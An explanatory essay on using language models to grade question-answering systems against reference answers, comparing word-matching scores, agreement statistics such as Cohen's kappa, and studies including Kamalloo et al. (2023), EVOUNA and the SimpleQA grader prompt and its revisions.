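# Can reference-answer model grading replace human evaluation of question answering?

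## What a grader decides and how its agreement with people is measured

Question answering systems answer questions asked in ordinary language. Researchers test them on fixed sets of questions, each paired with a reference answer, or gold answer, that counts as correct in the test. For the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" the reference answer would be "Mary Shelley". The system produces a candidate answer, perhaps "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley wrote it", and a grader decides whether it is right. The system's reported accuracy is the percentage of candidate answers graded as right.

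The grader can be a person. Researchers still check other methods against human grading, but it is slow and expensive. If ten systems each answer 5,000 questions, people have to read 50,000 answers. The alternative is a model grader, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and marking instructions, and returns a verdict. Much of the literature calls this an "LLM judge" or "autorater". Whether a model grader can replace people depends on how good the model is, what the grader has to decide, and what "replace" means. Studies differ on the last two.

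### Matching, truth and support

Matching means deciding whether the candidate answer means the same thing as the reference answer, given the question. This is narrower than deciding whether the candidate is true. A text supports a statement if it gives sufficient grounds for it, whether or not the statement is true.

An answer can match the reference, be true, or be supported by its citation without meeting all three conditions. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". The answer "Mary Shelley, who first published it in 1823" contains the reference but is partly false, since the book first appeared in 1818. "A woman" is true but does not match. "Mary Shelley", with a citation to the title page of the first edition, matches and is true, but the citation does not support it because that edition named no author. "Percy Shelley", with a citation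 to Walter Scott's 1818 review, is supported but false, because Scott attributed the novel to Mary Shelley's husband.

Instructions to graders combine these questions differently, so two graders may disagree about an answer simply because they were asked to judge different things. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), human graders had to say whether the candidate contained the meaning of the reference answer, a test the 1823 answer would pass. *LEGAL-UQA* (Faisal, Yousaf and colleagues, 2024), a set of questions in Urdu about Pakistan's constitution, used a stricter rule. A candidate had to convey the whole meaning of the reference without leaving out details, and anything it added had to be correct, so the 1823 answer would fail. For support, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a procedure in which people check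 whether an identified source backs up each statement a model makes.

### Scoring by shared words

The simplest way to match an answer to a reference is to compare their words. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from conferences between 2018 and 2024. It found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while only 17.1% used a model grader and 13.0% used human ratings.

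Two word-based scores recur throughout the literature, both in the form that *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, gave them. Exact match gives a candidate 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words (tokens):

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in candidate + words in reference)

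Where a question has several reference answers, the candidate gets its best score against any of them.

The correct candidate "The English novelist Mary Shelley wrote it as a teenager" has eight words without the articles, including both words of the reference, "Mary Shelley". Its F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.4, and its exact match is 0. The wrong candidate "Percy Shelley" shares only one word with the reference but has a higher F1, 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5.

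A third rule, "contains", accepts any candidate in which the reference appears as an unbroken string. It gets both of those right, but it rejects "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and accepts "Percy Shelley, not Mary Shelley". Even people lose marks on such measures. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against those of others and reported 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, with most mismatches caused by people including or dropping inessential words. Modern systems score even lower on exact match because they tend to reply in full sentences.

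### Counting agreements and errors

To find out how good a model grader is, researchers have people mark the same candidates and compare the verdicts. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, did this in a study of South Korean fire-safety law. Their questions came from a government petition portal, where members of the public had put them to the National Fire Agency, and the agency's official replies served as reference answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the candidate answers, and GPT-4o also graded them. Its instructions were to return 1 if the candidate was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise. Human raters marked the answers too, with this result:

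| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and people give the same verdict, here 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. If we take the human verdict as correct, the other two cells hold the grader's errors. A false accept is an answer that the grader passes and people call wrong (0.9%). A false reject is an answer that the grader fails and people call right (10.8%). This grader is strict, since it rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected.

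In one false reject, the question was whether any places on vehicle ramps open to the outside air need no fire detector. The official reply cautiously pointed to an exemption for places where outside air flows through, and told the questioner to consult the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight kinds of exempt place, including the relevant one. The human raters accepted it, but the grader did not. Chae and colleagues attribute most such cases to brief official replies, which led the grader to penalise candidates for being more specific than the reference. Another reason is probably that the human raters had the relevant legal documents and could judge whether the list was true. The grader's prompt held only the question, the official reply and the candidate, so it could do little more than compare the candidate with the reply.

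Percent agreement has a well-known weakness: two graders who both accept most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The chance level, p_e, is the share of answers on which the grader and the people would agree if they gave verdicts at random, each at their usual rate. For the fire-safety table, both would accept 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of the answers and both would reject 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, so p_e is 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

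Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how good a grader looks. In the Urdu study, Faisal and colleagues compared an automated grader with people on 1,116 answers from nine systems. The two agreed on 89.16% of them, slightly more than in the fire-safety study. But people had accepted 95.61% of the answers, so a grader that accepted every answer would have agreed with them 95.61% of the time. That grader's kappa would be 0, and the real grader's was 0.336. Raw agreement is also much higher than kappa in a different task, where graders pick the better of two chat replies. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on one such set and found raw agreement between 34 and 41 percentage points above kappa for every model.

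Kappa values from easy and hard tests are also not really comparable, because kappa depends on the batch of answers as much as on the grader. On the weakest of the nine Urdu systems, where people accepted 74% of the answers, the grader agreed with them 79.84% of the time and kappa was 0.527. On one of the strongest, agreement rose to 92.74% but kappa fell to 0.170, because people had rejected only one of that system's 124 answers, which left very little room for agreement beyond chance.

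### People as the yardstick

Verbal scales are not much help in judging whether 0.74 is good agreement. One common scale labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", while *Replacing Judges with Juries* describes values above 0.6 as moderate and reserves "strong" for those above 0.8. It is more useful to compare 0.74 with the agreement between two human graders. People disagree with each other too, so it makes little sense to expect a model to agree with them more closely than they agree among themselves.

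How closely that is varies a great deal with the task:

- On short trivia questions people hardly differ. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had three people mark 1,200 answers and found that each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was 0.96. (The figure flatters them slightly, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.)
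- Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had three trained annotators compare 1,994 answers with references, allowing half marks. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801.
- For automatically written literature surveys, which are long and call for more judgement, *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports 0.696 between human experts and 0.646 between the experts and a model.

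A grader at 0.74 would therefore be well below human agreement on trivia but above it on surveys. In the fire-safety study, two authors marked answers independently and reached a kappa of 0.88, clearly higher than the model grader's agreement.

Han and colleagues made the comparison a formal test by grouping a model grader with the three annotators. The grader passed if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average or above that range. Of 54 models, 27 passed both this test and an earlier check on correlation. The idea is sound, but three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from just three numbers.

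Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that agreement with people validates a grader only if the human verdicts are sound, and that researchers have often collected those verdicts with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. Their examples come mostly from tasks such as summarisation, where a word like "fluency" has no settled meaning. The objection is weaker when a person compares a short answer with a reference, but it still applies, as the two readings of the 1823 answer show.

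### Three meanings of "replace"

A team that replaces human graders with a model may want any of three things. It may want the model's verdict on each answer to agree with a person's about as well as a second person's would. A company that screens answers one by one before customers see them needs this. The team may only want a question-answering system's overall score to be accurate. Or it may want to rank several systems correctly, which is often enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a product.

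In the fire-safety study, the grader falls short of the human standard on single answers (0.74 against 0.88). It also underestimates accuracy, at 62.1% compared with 72.0% from human grades. The error in a score is false accepts minus false rejects, here 0.9 − 10.8 = −9.9 points. One can estimate and correct for this error with a small sample of human grades. The table covers only one model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the grader would rank systems correctly. If the grader scored every system ten points too low, the ranking would still be correct because their order wouldn't change.

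A score can also be right when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose people accept 70 answers out of 100, and a grader wrongly rejects 15 of those and wrongly accepts 15 of the other 30. The grader reports the same 70% score as people but agrees with them on only 70 answers, and its kappa is 0.29. Conversely, Thakur and colleagues found that graders with more than 90% agreement could still miss the human score by more than ten points. They compared models and word-matching rules as graders of nine systems' answers to 400 trivia questions.

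The ranking is often the easiest of the three to get right. In the same study, the "contains" rule had a Scott's pi of only 0.64, far below the human 0.96, but its ranking of the nine systems had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The rule made many mistakes, but at similar rates for every system. Disagreements between people can cancel out in the same way. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) describes the first large contest for general question answering systems. Human assessors had legitimate differences over whether a response answered the question, but comparisons between the systems stayed stable.

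A grader can agree closely with people on individual answers and still rank systems incorrectly. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions, and people accept 82 answers from system A and 80 from system B. A grader wrongly rejects four of A's answers and wrongly accepts one of B's. Its agreement with people is 96% on A and 99% on B, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.97, and few pairs of human graders would agree more closely. Yet it accepts 78 answers from A and 81 from B, so it ranks B first when people rank A first. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025) point out in *JuStRank* that checks on single verdicts overlook a grader's bias for or against particular systems, which is the kind of error that can change a ranking.

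Recent models vary widely in how well they agree with people, at least on a related task. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models re-judge 4,000 head-to-head comparisons between chat systems, without reference answers, and compared the results with users' votes. Agreement on single comparisons was low for all five, no doubt partly because each vote reflected one user's tastes. Two of the models had kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 but ranked the nine systems almost as the users did, reversing about two of the 36 possible pairs. Another, with a kappa of 0.05, reversed about fifteen.

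## The 2023 study that found no substitute for human graders

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (July 2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues compared several ways of grading the same answers: exact match, a model trained to match answers, a prompted language model, and people. They concluded that automated graders could not evaluate large language models and that there was, for the time being, "no substitute for human evaluation". Much of their evidence was that the prompted language model ranked the wrong system first out of twelve.

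### Twelve systems and 301 questions

The study used 301 questions randomly sampled from the 3,610 in the NQ-Open test set, all real queries that people typed into Google. NQ-Open includes only questions with answers of five tokens or fewer (Srivastava and Memon, 2024, *Towards Robust Evaluation*).

Ten of the twelve systems searched Wikipedia for relevant passages and either extracted a short answer or wrote one based on them. The other two used InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), an OpenAI language model, which answered from memory. The "zero-shot" version received only the question. The "few-shot" version also received 64 sample questions with their answers, which presumably taught it to keep its replies short. The twelve systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs.

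Two of the authors judged every pair. They saw only the question and an answer, without knowing whether it was a reference answer or which system had produced it, and they could search the web for evidence. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time, and a third person settled those cases. The human graders were therefore judging whether each answer was true, while the automated graders compared it with the reference answers.

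### A model trained to match answers

The trained model was BEM ("BERT matching"), which Bulian, Buck and colleagues built at Google and described in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022). Others had already tried to judge answers by more than shared words. In 2021, Si and colleagues added alternative names from a database to the list of reference answers, and Risch and colleagues trained a model to score how similar two answers were.

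Bulian and colleagues argued that similarity was the wrong thing to measure because it is symmetric, whereas whether two answers match can depend on which one is the reference. They defined a candidate as equivalent to the reference if, given the question, it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. One of their questions was why Warsaw has so many plant species, and the reference answer was "location". A candidate that explained what was special about the location deserved full credit. If that longer answer had been the reference, "location" alone would have left out something important.

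They collected more than 23,000 human judgments on this definition and trained BERT, a small language model, on 9,090 of them. The resulting model, BEM, takes the question, the reference and the candidate, and predicts whether people would call the two answers equivalent. It was right on 89.7% of held-out examples, compared with 76.0% for token F1. It also matched the authors' own verdicts on 87% of 300 answers to NQ-Open questions that exact match had rejected.

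Bulian and colleagues had trained BEM only on answers copied from a passage. In a small experiment in the same paper, BEM generally accepted answers to which a language model had added more specific details. They warned that such details might be invented.

The prompted grader needed no training. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, then asked, "Is candidate correct?" They expected its general knowledge to help. For example, one question asked for an earlier name of Beijing, and the reference answer was "Peking". "Jicheng" is also correct, but recognizing that requires knowledge beyond the reference. They repeated the test with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and reported the results in an appendix.

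### What exact match missed

The table gives the percentage of answers that each method accepted, for five of the twelve systems. The last row covers all twelve.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | GPT-4 as grader | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
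| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | |

Exact match was unusable for the two InstructGPT versions and too strict for the other systems. On average, its scores were 24 points lower than those from human graders. To find out why, Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted but that had failed exact match.

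Just over half of these answers (50.3%) had the same meaning as the reference but used different words. A name or date can be written correctly in many ways, and the reference list usually includes only a few. "B. R. Ambedkar" is the same man as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", and "ordinary citizens" is usually an acceptable answer when the reference is "citizens". Sometimes the answer contained the exact reference within a sentence, as when "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" fails against "1995".

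Another 20.6% came from questions with several right answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, where the reference answers omitted the US Postal Service. In 15.0%, the candidate answer and the reference differed in precision, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date when the American flag gained its fiftieth star. Most of the rest, about 14%, came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. One reference wrongly named the K'iche', a Maya people who live mainly in Guatemala, as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

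The other graders accepted most of these 493 answers, though BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. They handled differences in wording and precision well but did less well on list questions, and they were hardly better than exact match where the question or reference was at fault. Matching takes the reference as given, so that last result is not really a failure of matching.

### The wrong winner

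People ranked few-shot InstructGPT first and zero-shot InstructGPT tied for fourth. The InstructGPT grader scored the zero-shot version highest, more than nine points above the few-shot one. BEM also scored the zero-shot version higher, by four points.

The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the grader puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, adjusted for ties. Twelve systems make 66 pairs. The published scores show that exact match reversed 24 of them, BEM nine and the InstructGPT grader seven. BEM and the InstructGPT grader each reversed only one pair among the ten older systems, which searched Wikipedia. Their other reversals, eight for BEM and six for the InstructGPT grader, all involved a version of InstructGPT, a large language model, as one of the systems being ranked.

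Kamalloo and colleagues attributed the automatic graders' failures to long answers. Zero-shot InstructGPT tended to reply in full statements with extra information, some of it invented. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it named Jack Nicholson in convincing detail, although he won in 1976. People rejected 86 of its 301 answers, and the researchers classed 47 of these as "unattributable", meaning they could find no source to support them. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of the 47, and BEM accepted 18.

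A rough calculation supports this explanation. The InstructGPT grader accepted 232 answers from the zero-shot version and 204 from the few-shot version. Removing the 30 false accepts lowers the zero-shot count to 202, which puts the few-shot version ahead, as in the human grading. The same subtraction for BEM leaves 173 for the zero-shot version and 179 for the few-shot version. These gaps are still much smaller than the 13 answers that separated the two versions in the human grading, and the few-shot counts are uncorrected because no count of their false accepts is available.

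The InstructGPT grader scored one version of InstructGPT too high, but it scored the other eleven systems between two and eight points lower than people did. The gap was largest for few-shot InstructGPT. The errors on these two versions of InstructGPT made the grader's ranking wrong.

The authors repeated the experiment on 444 questions from a 2002 contest, whose reference answers are search patterns that cover several spellings. The patterns ranked the seven systems tested as people did, except for the order of the two InstructGPT versions. Under automated grading, none of the seven beat the best system from 2002, which had scored 88.1%, but human grading put InstructGPT ahead of it.

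### Did GPT-4 already weaken the conclusion?

Given the same prompt, GPT-4 accepted only 9 of the 47 unattributable answers, which is 3% of the 301 questions, compared with 10% for InstructGPT. Kamalloo and colleagues reported this improvement but still judged automated methods unreliable for grading answers from large language models.

GPT-4's grading called for caution. It gave the two InstructGPT versions identical scores of 68.8%, while human graders scored them 4.4 points apart. Its rank correlation was only slightly better, and its scores were still 3.3 points below the human scores on average. It also rejected "Jermaine Jackson" for one question even though the name was in the reference list, and twice answered "no" and then said the candidate was correct.

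Even so, the figure weakened the conclusion more than the authors acknowledged. Their main objection was that model graders accept long, invented answers, and a newer model had cut those errors by more than two thirds without any change to the method. Instead of overrating zero-shot InstructGPT, GPT-4 scored it 2.6 points too low, an error slightly smaller than its average. Only two of the six pairs it reversed involved InstructGPT. The remaining errors came mostly from ordinary strictness, which a small sample of human grades can measure.

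The authors were less categorical elsewhere. In their closing section, they called prompted grading a "reasonable substitute for human evaluation", except that it could not detect unattributable content in long answers. In the notes to their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *openqa-eval*, they recommended InstructGPT over GPT-4 because it was cheaper and they had seen no significant difference. That was fair for overall scores, but InstructGPT accepted more than three times as many invented answers as GPT-4.

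Within a year, a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs* (Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin, 2024), regraded the same answers with GPT-4 Turbo and a more detailed prompt. The few-shot version now scored higher, 71.1% to 65.1%, and Kendall's tau rose to 0.89, then to 0.91 when worked examples were added to that prompt. This removed the ranking error that much of the argument had relied on, but because the prompt also changed, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model.

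### EVOUNA, the larger companion study

In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested the same InstructGPT model as a grader on far more answers. Their dataset, EVOUNA, contains five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The systems were FiD, which searches Wikipedia, and four language models: text-davinci-003, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat.

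Wang and colleagues also used a different standard for human grading. They compared answers with the references and kept references that were factually wrong, discarding only those that were malformed or did not address the question. If an answer began with a direct reply and then explained it, only the direct reply counted, so an answer with an invented explanation could pass where Kamalloo and colleagues might have rejected it. Grading against the references also meant that some true answers were marked incorrect. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people look up the facts for a sample of EVOUNA answers and estimated that about 30% of those marked incorrect were factually correct.

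On Natural Questions, a second person agreed with the first on about 96% of answers. The model grader's agreement depended on which system it was grading:

| System | Average length in tokens | Word matching | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 4.8 | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 31.4 | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 39.9 | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 82.3% | 69.5% |

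Word matching here means exact match for FiD and the "contains" rule for the others. This crude method beat the model grader on three of the five systems. Across all systems, the grader's accuracy fell from 90% on answers of up to 35 tokens to 40% on those above about 175. As a result, it ranked FiD first and Bing Chat last, although people had accepted about 69% of FiD's answers and 80% of Bing Chat's.

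In both studies the grader made errors on long answers, but in opposite directions. In EVOUNA, the grader wrongly rejected 14.3% of all answers on Natural Questions and wrongly accepted 3.3%. The contrast between the studies is sharpest for text-davinci-003 without examples, which both teams tested on questions from the same collection and graded with the same model. Kamalloo and colleagues' grader scored it 5.7 points too high, and Wang and colleagues' grader scored it 6.7 points too low. The teams used different samples of questions and different human standards, but the graders' own acceptance rates were also far apart, at 77.1% and 58.8%. Differences between the prompts probably explain a large part of this gap. One prompt asked only whether the candidate was correct, while the other asked whether it was correct "according to the question and golden answers".

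In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agreement depended heavily on the prompt. Asking the grader to reason step by step before its verdict raised agreement on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4%, but lowered it on FiD's from 93.6% to 90.2%. Asking for the verdict first and a reason afterwards lowered agreement for every system, to 55.6% for Bing Chat.

The graders behind these figures are all outdated. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, and much stronger models have replaced both it and the original GPT-4. On the EVOUNA answers that Feng and colleagues rechecked, BEM gave factually wrong answers an average score of 0.40 out of 1, while a 2026 language model given the same references gave them 0.03.

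## How a grader with a reference answer works

In the 2023 study, Kamalloo and colleagues asked their grader little more than whether the candidate answer was correct. Later graders receive far longer instructions. Other researchers have often adapted the grader from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes the grader's full prompt, which is about 960 words long.

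### One grading call

The grader is a ChatGPT model that handles one answer at a time. A program pastes the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer into a fixed prompt. Suppose the question is which Dutch player scored a goal in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". The grader has three labels to choose from:

- "Correct" means that the candidate contains the whole reference and nothing that contradicts it. "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" qualifies.
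- "Incorrect" means that something in the candidate contradicts the reference, even tentatively. "Virgil van Dijk" fails, and so does "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst".
- "Not attempted" means that the candidate leaves out some or all of the reference but does not contradict it, as in "I don't know the answer to that question".

The third label separates "I don't know" responses from made-up answers. A grader with only two labels would have to mark both as wrong.

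Before presenting the answer to be graded, the prompt gives examples of each label, all for a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct, because hedging is acceptable if the names are right. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. "Malia" alone is also incorrect, but an answer that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other daughter is labeled "not attempted".

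Other rules cover cases that often cause trouble. The grader should forgive misspelled names and ignore details in the reference that aren't needed to answer the question. For example, "San Francisco" matches the reference "San Francisco, California" if the question is which city OpenAI is headquartered in. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so 124,000 matches a reference of "120k" but 113,000 does not.

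The grader must reply with only the letter A, B or C, which makes its verdict easy for a program to read. Free text can be ambiguous, as when GPT-4 in the 2023 study answered "no" and then called the candidate correct. But the letter comes without reasons, so anyone who wants to know why the grader rejected an answer has to guess. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two of the grades.

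### From labels to a score

With three labels, a single accuracy figure does not describe a system well. SimpleQA therefore combines the share of all questions that the system answered correctly with the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. The F-score is their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two. A system that answered one question correctly and declined the rest would score 100% on attempted questions, but its F-score would be close to zero.

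Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt 35.0%. It therefore attempted 65.0% and was right on 28.9 ÷ 65.0 = 44.5% of those. Its F-score is

2 × 28.9 × 44.5 ÷ (28.9 + 44.5) = 35.0%

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly (38.2%), but it attempted nearly everything and got 60.8% wrong. Its F-score was 38.4%, only slightly higher than Claude's.

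If c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the same score can be written as

F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

This form shows how the F-score rewards guessing. A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and an unattempted one adds 1, so the penalty for a wrong guess is small. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains, on average, by guessing when it is at least 50% sure, but much less certain guesses can also help. A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than about half the current F-score, a threshold of 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

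"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" also describes a score without the loophole, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an unattempted one and −p for a wrong one. The choice of p is somewhat arbitrary. With p = 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 28.9 − 36.1 = −7.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-4o gets −22.6, so Claude scores higher. With p = 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the eight models tested came close.

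### Matching and verification

The SimpleQA grader does not have to work out who scored against Argentina, because it is given a reference answer to compare with the response. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks that people often lump together as "LLM-as-a-judge". Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question, *a* the reference answer, which belongs to *A*, and *R* the response. Verification means deciding whether *R* belongs to *A*, while matching only requires deciding whether *R* is equivalent to *a*.

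Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than judging it without one, because someone else has already found the correct answer. One SimpleQA question asks for the date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. Without a reference, the grader would have to know the date or look it up. With the reference "October 23, 2018", it only has to recognise the same date in another format. In mathematics, a simple program can often tell whether two expressions are equal, but checking an expression without a reference may mean solving the problem.

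Chandak and colleagues compared grading with and without reference answers on hard problems from the mathematics dataset MATH, using a rule-based checker as the standard. Without the reference answers, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, agreed with the checker at a Scott's pi of 0.72. With them, it reached 0.98, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

A grader can be useful on questions that it cannot answer. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, and used GPT-4o mini with an adapted SimpleQA prompt to grade the answers. GPT-4o mini got none of the 111 hardest questions right, with or without search, partly because a question was included in this group only if a set of models that included GPT-4o mini had failed it. Yet its grades agreed with those of two authors on 98 of 100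 answers.

Matching loses its advantage when a question has many different correct answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a cycle. Checking a graph for a cycle is quick, but working out whether it has the same structure as the reference graph can be much harder. Their argument is about difficulty, but a worse problem is that matching can give the wrong verdict even when the grader does it perfectly. If the question is "Name a prime number above 100" and the reference is 101, an answer of 103 is correct but does not match.

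The same weakness made graders reject correct answers to list questions in the 2023 study. The reference can list every correct answer if there are only a few. When there are too many to list, the grader has to verify the answer, or a program has to test it directly.

SimpleQA mostly avoids the problem through its choice of questions. Its question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to avoid questions whose answers change over time. Even so, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed. This careful wording is one reason grading works so well on SimpleQA, and real users rarely word their questions as carefully.

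### Answers that the grader could not settle

Some long replies from modern systems don't fit neatly under any of the three labels. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for such replies while preparing a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. They collected answers from several models and graded each one 10 times with the original prompt. They set the grader's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its output, to 2.0, a high value. At that setting, the grader still chooses the same label nearly every time if that label is much more probable than the others, but on a close call the label varies. They then read the answers whose grades varied most.

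They found four recurring patterns, with one example of each:

| Question | Reference | Candidate, shortened | What was in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who served until 27 May 1950 | Whether extra information makes it wrong |
| How many stars per hour could Annie Jump Cannon classify by 1913? | 200 | Three a minute, or 180 an hour | Whether an approximate number is right |
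| What is the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988? | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | No such player in the major databases | Whether a claim that no answer can be found is an attempt |
| How many years did Burt work in his department in the series *Severance*? | 7 | The series gives no exact number, but it was a long time | Whether a soft refusal is an attempt |

The original prompt is partly to blame. Its rule for numbers is unclear when the reference ends in zeros. If "200" has one significant figure, 180 rounds to 200 and is correct, but if it has three, 180 is wrong. One of the prompt's examples also breaks the rule by accepting 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres.

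The method finds answers that the grader grades inconsistently, but it can't detect a mistake that the grader makes all 10 times. Finding those mistakes requires human grades.

### Rewriting the prompt

For numbers, Haas and colleagues dropped the rule about significant figures and wrote an acceptable range into each reference where a margin made sense. The reference "8,282" became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". They allowed about 1% either way for most medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. Around 44% of the numeric answers, mainly small counts, still had to be exact. A reference of 200 would normally get a range of about 198 to 202, so an answer of 180 would be marked wrong.

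The ranges make the grader's task clearer, but they change what counts as knowing the answer. One question asks for "the exact number of visitors" to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, but the range accepts answers that are off by more than 100,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4% when the researchers added the ranges.

They also told the grader to judge only the part of a reply that answers the question and to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference. This rule settles the case of the governor of Assam. They added more examples of evasive replies, such as "I cannot find any information", all labelled "not attempted".

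The final change is that a candidate offering several guesses must now commit to one, which the grader then judges. If it doesn't commit, the grader labels the reply "not attempted". Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent candidates from raising their scores by listing guesses. But the original prompt had labelled one such reply ("either Malia and Sasha", or two other pairs) as incorrect, and "not attempted" lowers the F-score less than "incorrect" does. The new rule is therefore more lenient for that kind of reply.

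Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, had the opposite worry. Their benchmark has 938 questions about Korean culture, and they found that the SimpleQA grader used "not attempted" too freely. They added counterexamples of three kinds of reply that should count as incorrect:

- False refusals, in which the model invents a reason for not answering. Asked for the first non-Italian to win the International Puccini Award (the soprano Sumi Jo), one model replied that there were "no clear records".
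- Irrelevant answers, such as one that named the wrong painter when the question asked for a painter's courtesy name.
- Replies that break down into gibberish.

To test the new prompt, Ko and colleagues reviewed the outputs of one Korean model, HCX SEED 14B in its reasoning mode. The grader agreed with human experts on "not attempted" versus "incorrect" in 75.27% of cases with the earlier prompt and 97.58% with the new one. That is a large gain from a few added examples, but it was measured on only one model's outputs. The experts presumably also used Ko and colleagues' stricter definition. If so, the earlier prompt scored lower partly because it followed a different rule.

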